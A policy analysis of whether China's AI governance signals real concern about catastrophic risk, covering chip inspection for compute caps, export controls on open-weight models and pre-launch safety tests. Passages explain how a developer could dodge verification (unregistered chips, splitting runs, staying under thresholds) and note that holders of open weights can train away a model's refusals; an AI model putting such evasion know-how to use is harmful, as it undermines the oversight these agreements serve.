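Spies, defectors and employees who leak information could fill some of the gaps in inspection. Foreign intelligence agencies can gather information without Beijing's permission, but a whistleblower programme works only if employees dare to use it. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite a Reuters report that Chinese officials have discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. An inspection agreement would have to exempt people who report violations from any such offence, and Chinese engineers would have to trust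 the exemption.

### What an inspector could see of a large run

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above some size, with limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100s 90 days if each chip delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a reasonable figure in practice. If it takes four domestic Chinese chips to match one from Nvidia, the same run would need about 130,000 of them.

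The table assumes that each chip of either type draws about one kilowatt, including cooling. The last row assumes a register of one million chips with tamper-proof logs that let inspectors tell whether any chip they pick took part in the run.

| | Nvidia chips | Domestic chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for a 90-day run | 32,000 | 130,000 |
| Power | 32 MW | 130 MW |
| Duration on a single 10 MW site | 290 days | 3.2 years |
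| Random chip checks for a 95% chance of detection | 92 | 22 |

If either version of the 90-day run took place at a single site, the site would be easy to find from space. An inspector who visited would see the racks, the cabling and a heavy, steady electrical load. But the same building might be serving a chatbot to millions of customers, and the inspector couldn't tell from a visit or the electricity bill whether it had been used for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The inspector would need the logs or the taps that are still in development to determine that.

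Weaker chips make cheating harder. A cluster small enough to stay under the satellite limit could finish the run in under ten months with Nvidia chips, but would need more than three years with domestic ones, by which time the model would be badly out of date. Inspectors making random checks would also catch the domestic run sooner because it uses more chips. The number of inspections needed grows with the number of registered chips. By Shavit's figures, about 60 chip inspections a year would catch a run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP among 100,000 chips, but catching it among ten million would take about 6,000.

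The most useful chips for cheating are therefore foreign ones that were never registered. If the 1.12 million chips that Epoch can't assign to a Chinese company were as fast as an H100, a run of this size would need only about 3 percent of them. The operator could also spread the work over 32 sites of 1,000 chips each. Start-ups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, but those models had at most 10 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

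Inspectors could also miss China's most important training runs, even with access to every data centre in the country. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese developers still do most of their frontier training on advanced Nvidia hardware that they reach through partners abroad. An agreement would have to cover the compute that Chinese companies rent as well as what they own, and the host countries would have to cooperate.

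A limit written in FLOP also goes out of date, because developers need less compute for the same capability as algorithms improve. If the capability that worried the negotiators later took only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, a developer could do it in 90 days with 3,200 Nvidia chips. Those chips would draw about 3 MW, well below what satellites reliably detect. A developer can also stay under a limit by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by giving a finished model more compute when it answers questions.

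### What Beijing would expose

By accepting inspection, Beijing would reveal secrets about how far it is behind the United States. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He reportedly added that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Cheung and Wang's source is a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the figures may be unreliable.

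Spending data make the 5 percent figure at least plausible. In 2025 the four biggest American technology firms spent at least $350 billion on AI. Their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion, about a ninth as much, and China's domestic chips are individually less powerful. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Zhipu, has said that the gap in compute and performance may not have narrowed at all. But Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end coding in July 2026. China seems to be less far behind in models than in chips.

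An inspected declaration would replace these estimates with a count. The count would include any chips that reached China in breach of American export controls, and inspectors who recorded serial numbers could help Washington trace the dealers. The declaration might also identify the foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to Graylin and colleagues, Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. If Washington blocked such rentals, China could lose some of its best training capacity. The United States has no comparable secret to protect, so it would lose less by making the same declaration.

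Inspectors would also learn how well China's own chips work. Engineers in Shanghai described Huawei's processors as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100". Huawei tries to compensate by linking up to 8,192 of them into a single system. Measurements of speed, power and failures would show how well that works. Beijing might dislike either result, because poor performance would weaken its bargaining position in trade talks and good performance would strengthen the American case for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

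Military sites would be the hardest to open to inspectors. The armed forces can use the same chips as a technology company, so an agreement that exempted them would leave an obvious place to hide a training run. The chemical weapons treaty addresses a similar problem by letting the host country cover equipment and restrict access to rooms. In a data centre, a hash could protect the contents of a military model, but inspectors would still learn that the cluster existed, where it was and roughly how large it was. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. Smaller military systems would therefore not be inspected, but Beijing would still have to reveal any large ones.

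These losses make inspection costly. Whether acceptance would be good evidence of concern also depends on what Beijing would get in return.

### Why a country that is behind might want a cap

A verified cap on compute restrains the leader most. Suppose, using Liang's figure, that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 5. If the two agreed on a ceiling of 50 units each, the United States would have to shut down half its stock, while China could still expand its own tenfold. Even if China doubled its compute every year, it would take a little over three years to reach the ceiling. A government with no fear of AI could find such an agreement very attractive.

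In the notation used earlier, suppose inspection would harm China by 4 units, while the goodwill would benefit it by 2 and the restraint on American companies by 3. The benefits exceed the harm, so a positioning government would sign. Signing would look like a sacrifice because the government would really have exposed its chip stock, but it would have gained 1 unit overall.

China's side benefit depends on the kind of cap. A freeze at present levels would lock in America's lead of 20 to 1, and a government in Beijing that was only positioning itself would hate it. A limit on the size of single training runs would remove only part of that lead. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a Chinese company with 32,000 good chips could train a model as large as anyone's. American companies could no longer use their biggest clusters for bigger runs, but they would keep their advantage in running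 experiments and serving customers. Accepting a freeze would therefore be much better evidence of China's concern than accepting a limit on training runs.

Beijing has been slow to ask for a cap, even though one might benefit the country that is behind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" with China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported that Beijing was not interested in slowing down on Washington's terms. The article quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and called AI a "core sovereignty capability".

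A company executive's proposal is not a treaty offer, and "pacing" could easily mean a freeze, but distrust may explain more. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese participants in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. If Beijing thinks the chance of American compliance is only 50%, the expected value of restraining American companies falls from 3 units to 1.5. The total benefit is then 3.5, below the cost of 4, so the positioning government refuses.

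A worried government has a similar problem, because complying alone may put it at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger, as Baker and colleagues point out. JD Vance, the American vice president, expressed the same doubt in a 2025 interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues. He said he didn't know whether the United States should pause, because China might not. Inspections of American sites could therefore matter as much to China as inspections of Chinese sites would to the United States.

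### What China has said about verification

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk, but the measures they have announced don't require either to open a data centre to inspection. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's statement of 26 September, which provides for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next talks had not yet taken place by 17 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by then who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

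Chinese specialists have gone a little further in private. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai supported, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Participants in one session also proposed that countries recognise one another's safety tests and use a common format for reporting incidents. They cited as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which helped the American and Soviet navies avoid collisions.

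A standard for testing models is much less intrusive than a count of chips, so the IAEA comparison is a weaker endorsement of inspection than it sounds. A developer could have a finished model tested to an international standard without disclosing where it trained the model or on what hardware. The support also came from unnamed individuals in conversation. It suggests that Chinese negotiators would have colleagues at home willing to discuss verification, but it is weak evidence of what the leadership would accept.

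Graylin accepts that Beijing gives up little with many of its openings, and he thinks the sceptics are right about its motives. He would still pursue such arrangements if they improved on the status quo and gave each side something new to verify. That is a good reason to negotiate, but a useful arrangement may still be poor evidence of concern if China gives up little by accepting it.

### Four ways to accept inspection

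Beijing could accept the same cap as the United States, with inspectors in both countries. It could agree that each country will report its chips and large training runs and let the other check them, without limiting the number of chips or the training runs. It could publish its own declaration without admitting inspectors. Or it could admit foreign inspectors first and hope that the United States follows.

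The probabilities below are rough guesses, and those in the top two rows are conditional on Washington having made a serious offer. As before, the observer starts 30 percent confident that Beijing is worried.

| Action | Worried government acts | Positioning government acts | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if China acts | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap, inspected | 60% | 35% | 1.7 | 42% | 21% |
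| Mutual declaration, inspected | 50% | 25% | 2 | 46% | 22% |
| Declaration alone, no inspectors | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 39% | 29% |
| Inspectors admitted first | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 81% | 29% |

A mutual declaration would require less of China than an equal cap, but accepting it would be slightly better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. China would reveal its chips in both cases, but only the cap would hold back American companies, so a government seeking only a strategic advantage would have more reason to accept the cap. A mutual declaration would also give that government some benefits, such as a better view of American training runs, but probably not enough to make up for revealing its restricted chips.

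A declaration without inspectors would let Beijing choose what to reveal. Analysts could compare the declared total with satellite images and trade records, but they would struggle to prove that it omitted a few tens of thousands of chips. The contents of the declaration would matter more than the act of making it. If Beijing admitted to having a large stock of restricted chips, it would be volunteering information that could only hurt it, and the ratio would be well above 1.5.

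Admitting inspectors before the United States does would be by far the strongest signal of concern, because China would reveal its secrets with no guarantee of seeing America's. Even a worried government would hardly ever take that risk, so observers should infer almost nothing from the fact that China hasn't. It would be more informative if China refused a serious American offer of mutual inspection, and the United States could find out whether it would by making such an offer.

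Beijing could also start with a trial at one civilian data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes because many of the tools have never been tried with a real operator, and a single site would expose far less than a national count. If Beijing chose the site, it could pick one full of domestic chips where it had nothing to hide, much as it showed diplomats a disused nuclear plant in Chongqing. If the inspectors drew the site at random from a list of large clusters, Beijing would risk them finding restricted chips there.

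## Withholding the weights of the strongest models

Beijing could withhold the weights of China's best models without inspectors or an agreement with Washington. Chinese companies have released many of their strongest systems as open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and alter. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina at Stanford University, points out that officials certainly have the means to stop such releases. He infers that they did not see DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. If officials refused a release, China would lose some of the influence its open models have won abroad, and the models already released would remain available.

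### Why a release is permanent

A company that keeps its weights private lets people use the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects other software to the company's servers. The company can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair a faulty safeguard or switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Moonshot could not disable Kimi K3 for everyone, because other people hold copies of it.

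Cheung and Wang note that once people have modified a model's weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the weights went. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a cyber attack, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusal away. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives this as a reason that open models are more vulnerable to abuse than closed ones. If researchers discover a dangerous ability after a release, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone delete the old one.

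A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States has the power but already has stronger models. This argument is only partly convincing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100s. Few people own that many, but renting 40 would cost $80 an hour at $2 each, the rate DeepSeek used in 2024 to calculate the cost of training its V3 model. One copy running at that price is no match for a state's cyber forces, but a criminal gang could afford it. The weights will also still be in circulation when chips are cheaper.

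### What China gains by publishing

Open release has brought Chinese companies users they would otherwise have struggled to reach. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025, Cheung and Wang report. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, more than of any other family of models there. Downloads are a rough measure of influence, since some people download a model and never use it. A stronger sign is that Singapore's national AI programme built one of its own models on Qwen.

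Chinese companies release their weights partly to win the trust of foreign customers. A foreign bank that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to China. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after R1, an open model, made DeepSeek famous. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

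Some Chinese scholars expect the models to spread Chinese standards as well. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, calls this "using technology to carry rules" and argues that countries which adopt the models will naturally accept the standards and norms that come with them. He may be too optimistic, because anyone who can alter the weights can also remove any norms they dislike, although software built around Qwen is somewhat easier to keep on Qwen than to move to another model.

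Open weights also help China with its shortage of chips. A company with few advanced chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. When outside firms host an open model, they supply the chips, and Moonshot and Alibaba now ask those firms for a share of the revenue. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a published model directly, which reduces reliance on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers write for. Developers abroad contribute improvements without pay. Washington has little power to interfere because no US rule in force covers published weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule would have required licences only for closed weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect.

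Beijing would keep some of these benefits if it ended public releases. It could still have companies share their weights privately with Huawei, state banks or the armed forces, which need them to run a model offline on classified data. The change would mainly hurt foreign users, China's reputation for sharing its best work, and start-ups that use open releases to attract investors and staff. Some companies would recover part of their lost revenue by selling access through an API. Withholding the weights would therefore be a real sacrifice, but a smaller one than the full list of benefits from openness suggests.

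### From closed meetings to a public draft

Chinese legal scholars were discussing limits on open release before the government made any public proposal. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control in May 2026, at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology related to national security would in principle stay closed, or be open only to a strictly controlled group.

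Huang Li, whose research is supported by a major state social science grant, proposed a list of models that nobody may release openly. A model would go on the list if its weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's and Chen's schemes might restrict many of the same models, but they would be different evidence about motive. Chen's upper tiers depend on how much a technology matters to the nation, so they could include a commercially valuable but harmless model, whereas Huang's list depends on how someone could misuse a model.

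Over roughly the same weeks, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which licenses technology exports, held closed meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others. Reuters reported the talks in early July, citing three people familiar with them. Officials and companies discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some not yet released. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

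The reported motives were mixed. Two of the sources said that the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, which could exploit software vulnerabilities, and about Washington using it against China. They feared a dangerous capability, but one that the United States held. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security firm 360, concluded that China needs a Mythos of its own. Other measures from the same year look more like attempts to protect technology. In April the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June Beijing tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology. Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that by late July the government was considering controls on training data and chip designs as well as on weights.

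Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, a week after the Reuters report, and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Between the two dates, Xi gave a speech in Shanghai in which he praised open source and then turned to risk and control. Webster thinks that some listeners misread the praise as settling the question, and that the leadership wanted both openness and control but had not yet decided how to balance them. Late that month Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the logic of tiers to a general audience.

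### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26.

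The draft's thresholds for large models are 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking. DIGITIMES mentioned the ranking in its headline, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

These thresholds would cover different models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under the size limit, and Kimi K3 is over it. DeepSeek is reportedly training a model of about 2 trillion parameters and plans one of 8 trillion, while Alibaba is aiming for 5 to 10 trillion, so most Chinese flagships will probably exceed the size limit soon. The compute threshold is much harder to reach. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3. At the useful speed per chip assumed earlier for the H100, that is about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

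A model's size no longer closely tracks the compute used to train it, because the largest models now use only a small share of their parameters at a time. V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its parameters, about 3 percent, for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so a model of V4-Pro's design would have to train on about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A developer could also stay under the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and training it for longer.

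The proposed bans include AI technology for generating and automatically altering malicious code. They also cover agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work, and large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

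The draft would regulate most ways of reaching foreign users more lightly or not at all. The ministry's spokesperson explained these rules in answers published with the announcement. The table shows how the draft would apply to a model in the restricted class.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
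| Light version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |

A company would thus need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign hospital, but would get permission almost automatically to release the same weights to the whole world. This arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to keep dangerous models away from criminals, since the hospital is a known customer and nobody knows who downloads a public file. Open release brings China influence, whereas a private transfer may mostly enrich one company or one foreign competitor.

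The rules are not yet final, but a registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of its owner to a foreign party. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. When they register, they must give the technology, the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. Safety test results are not among the main items listed in the announcement.

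DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the requirement began, according to a Yuyuan Tantian report cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Such quick registration is hard to reconcile with a serious examination of what the models can do, and it suggests that open releases will continue. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued that Beijing was not stopping open releases but was making clear that it could.

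The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The two ministries can still change the thresholds or the treatment of open releases before they issue the final catalogue, and registration continues until that catalogue takes effect.

### Limits that companies set themselves

Chinese companies sometimes hold back weights without any order from the state. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has opened most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. Alibaba then also kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, but went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8.

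Webster thinks Alibaba most likely kept Qwen 3.6 closed for business reasons. Alibaba is a large cloud provider, so unlike a start-up it has the servers to meet demand and other services to sell to the customers it attracts. Its later return to open weights supports this view. If Alibaba had closed Qwen 3.6 because it was too dangerous to publish, it would have needed much better safeguards to justify opening a later model in the series.

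Some limits are closer to safety measures. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Moonshot waited 11 days after announcing Kimi K3 to release its full weights, and has placed curbs on Kimi's use for cyber offence. A staged release lowers risk if the developer studies how people use the model in the meantime and is willing to cancel the last stage. Curbs trained into a model are weaker once its weights are public, and an analysis by the American and British governments found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A company's caution is also poor evidence that the government is concerned, unless officials told the company to be careful.

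### Judging the draft clause by clause

Beijing gave safety as a reason for the draft. Xinhua quotes the spokesperson as saying that China and other countries need to deal with AI's "proliferation and loss-of-control risks" together, and repeats the official aim of keeping AI under human control. But in the full answers, the spokesperson also used the Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), in a single sentence about all three fields, including solar power. Since solar cells can't escape human direction, the word there must mean that a technology spreads beyond the state's control. Its appearance in an export rule is therefore weak evidence of concern about rogue AI. The individual provisions are more informative.

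The top-ten threshold protects a competitive asset. If ten better models appear next year, a model that could help someone make a pathogen will drop out of the top ten without becoming any less dangerous. The spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. This is defensible on safety grounds if stronger models are already free to download, because holding back a weaker one then prevents little harm. The defence fails if the stronger models are closed American ones, because criminals can't download those.

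The ban on malicious-code technology is tied much more closely to a hazard. The spokesperson said that non-state or hostile groups might use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, and that this could endanger all of humanity as well as China. The same draft bans exports of technology involving pathogens, again with a reference to the health of all people. Still, a government with little interest in catastrophic risk would also want to keep such tools from its enemies, and China would lose few legitimate sales. The bans also cover only exports, so they don't stop a Chinese laboratory from building the malicious-code tools or the Chinese state from using them.

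Licences for AI that finds software vulnerabilities could serve either purpose. Such AI can help people repair software or break into it, and a state that collects vulnerabilities for its own spies has reason to control it. The ban on exporting models trained on the state's core data protects secrets, since it would apply even to a model whose only danger was that it could reveal that data.

Exempting online access is consistent with concern about risk, because the developer keeps the weights and can cut off a user. The near-automatic licence for open releases is harder to reconcile with that concern. The promise of easier exports to members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making is also harder to reconcile with it, because a country's membership does not make the model it receives any safer.

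The table gives rough estimates of how often each type of government would include a given provision in export rules for AI. The last column again starts from 30 percent confidence that Beijing is worried.

| Provision | Worried government | Positioning government | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten threshold | 60% | 60% | 1 | 30% |
| Ban on exporting malicious-code technology | 80% | 65% | 1.2 | 35% |
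| Online access exempt | 85% | 90% | 0.9 | 29% |
| Easier exports to members of the cooperation organization | 40% | 55% | 0.7 | 24% |
| Near-automatic licences for open releases | 40% | 60% | 0.7 | 22% |

Multiplying all five ratios would be wrong, because the lenient provisions come from the same wish to keep Chinese AI spreading abroad. Combining only the ratios for the malicious-code ban and the automatic licences gives about 0.8, which lowers the estimate from 30 percent to about 26 percent. The draft is therefore slight evidence against concern, although it is stricter than the rules it would replace. Someone who thought a worried government would be as keen on open models as an unworried one would leave the estimate unchanged or raise it a little.

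### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster expects officials to restrict open releases only when they see risks that can't be reduced in other ways and that outweigh the economic and reputational gains. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead them to do so. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, so someone who used an open model to organise a protest would still have to reach the public through channels the state controls. The best models also need expensive hardware to run at full capacity.

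A cyber threat to China itself seems more likely to persuade Chinese officials. If a Chinese developer published a model as capable as Mythos, criminals could use it against Chinese hospitals or power grids. A disaster traced to a Chinese model would also damage the country's reputation abroad, and Webster recalls how China was blamed over Covid. But he warns that the threat depends on more than a model's capability. Anthropic also had a skilled security team and a great deal of computing power when it found alarming vulnerabilities with Mythos. China was already very exposed to attacks by other states, so a new open model may not change officials' sense of danger as much as outsiders expect.

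That reasoning is stronger for hostile states than for small groups. A state that wants to attack China already has experts and strong models. A small group has neither, and a model that can do most of the work by itself reduces the need for experts. As models get better at working alone, Beijing can rely less on the shortage of skilled attackers.

The other possible trigger is a demonstration, preferably in a laboratory, that an open model could help design a new pathogen. This could persuade leaders who had ignored written warnings. Even then, they might not forbid open releases, because developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse, and Webster notes that China's existing rules already cover many stages of development. Officials may also feel they have time. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies would probably encounter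 any new danger first.

A ban might therefore come late even from a worried government, so the continued release of open models is only modest evidence of indifference. A ban would be better evidence that Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously if it were prompted by a laboratory result, before anyone had suffered harm, than if it followed an attack on Chinese networks, since observers would already expect Beijing to want to prevent such attacks.

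### A refusal that would be telling

If MOFCOM refused to let Moonshot publish the successor to Kimi K3, observers would learn little from the refusal alone about China's concern for catastrophic risk, because it would also keep valuable technology from foreign competitors. They would learn a little more from the reason the ministry gave. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (July 2025), an English translation of the current list, shows that the state may restrict an export to protect national security or "human health or safety", among other reasons. The ministry could cite national security whatever its motive, or nearly so. A finding that the model could help someone make a pathogen, break into power grids or evade its operators' control would be more specific, and outside experts could ask to see the tests behind it.

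The best evidence of concern about catastrophic risk would be a limit on the same model at home. A government that wants to protect technology from foreigners has no reason to keep it from Chinese companies, which could use it to compete. Suppose that by blocking the foreign release, China loses 3 units of users and influence but gains 1 unit of goodwill and protects know-how worth 3. A government that cares only about its competitive position comes out 1 unit ahead, so it blocks the release. If restricting the model at home too raises the loss to 6, that government ends up 2 units behind and won't do it. A government that is worried about catastrophic risk and values the reduction in risk at 5 units still comes out 3 ahead.

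The limit on use within China would have to cover the security services and armed forces as well as private companies. Otherwise, Beijing would be reserving a powerful tool for itself, which would also benefit a government that was only positioning itself. A temporary limit could reflect sincere concern if the developer had to fix a specific fault before release. It would be less convincing if the ministry lifted the limit as soon as a rival released a better model.

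The model's popularity matters for the same reason as limits on its use in China, since blocking a model that few people wanted would sacrifice almost nothing. Suppose Beijing refused to let a leading company publish a popular model, citing biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks, and limited its use in China too. An observer might think this 20 percent likely from a worried government and 2 percent likely from a positioning one. That ratio of 10 would raise the observer's confidence that the government was worried from 30 percent to 81 percent. A refusal that applied only abroad might be 40 percent likely from a worried government and 25 percent likely from a positioning one, and would raise confidence to only 41 percent. If Beijing did neither, observers should lower their estimate only moderately, because a worried government might prefer to have the developer make the model safer and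 then publish it.

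## Binding safety tests for frontier models

Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to be tested before launch, so its regulators already have practice checking models. But the tests mainly cover forbidden content and barely address catastrophic risk. A law that also required tests for dangerous abilities would fill this gap. Beijing would give up little, however, until officials used the law to hold back a model that a leading company wanted to launch.

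### What a company must test today

China's Interim Measures for generative AI cover services that produce text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every chatbot, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The company gives the CAC's provincial office an account of its training data, blocked keywords, test questions and test results. Officials also ask the model their own questions before the national office decides on the registration. Several hundred services had registered by the end of 2025.

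A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out the tests. The company must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

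The 31 risks do not include a model's potential to help design a pathogen, break into a power grid or evade its operators' control. The closest is the promotion of terrorism and violence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, found that China's first national AI security standards dealt with current harms, not emerging frontier risks. An earlier technical document, from February 2024, told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

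Adding weapons questions to the existing test would not be enough. If a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks in 20 different ways has a 64 percent chance of getting an answer. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward answers, but one useful answer about a pathogen could lead to a disaster. The measures also exempt models that a company uses only internally, and they may not cover publishing weights for download, which is arguably not a public service.

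Beijing is still willing to issue binding rules on AI. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that in April the industry ministry and nine other institutions ordered universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they start. As under the 2023 ethics rules, some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. This is the closest Chinese law comes to requiring a test before internal use, but the developer's own committee usually does the first review. In the same month, the CAC and four other agencies banned virtual partners for minors, but softened a draft requirement that a person take over the conversation when a user talks of suicide. If companies got that safeguard relaxed, they would presumably fight much harder against a rule that could stop a flagship model.

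### Warnings that bind nobody

Chinese officials discuss loss of control mostly in voluntary documents. The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and the national computer emergency team wrote under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version, released in September 2024, raised the possibility of future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, added a scenario in which AI first makes a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle of "preventing loss of control". It also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

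Officials presented version 3.0 of the framework in Jinan on 14 September 2026. It deals more fully with agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, with AI in robots and other machines, and with the safety of open-source software. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as non-binding but a possible preview of standards and perhaps regulations.

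The national test standard is formally only a recommendation, but companies follow it because the CAC decides whether to register them. The CAC could add tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks to registration in the same way, without a new law. It has not done so in the more than two years since the first framework appeared. This is some evidence that officials do not see the danger as urgent, though good tests are hard to design and Chinese models were further behind in 2024.

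The CAC's own warnings have become more specific. In early September 2026 it flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In May it and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour and saying that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Other warnings concern foreign models. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That warning doesn't show concern about what Chinese models might do, because a government without that concern would also give it.

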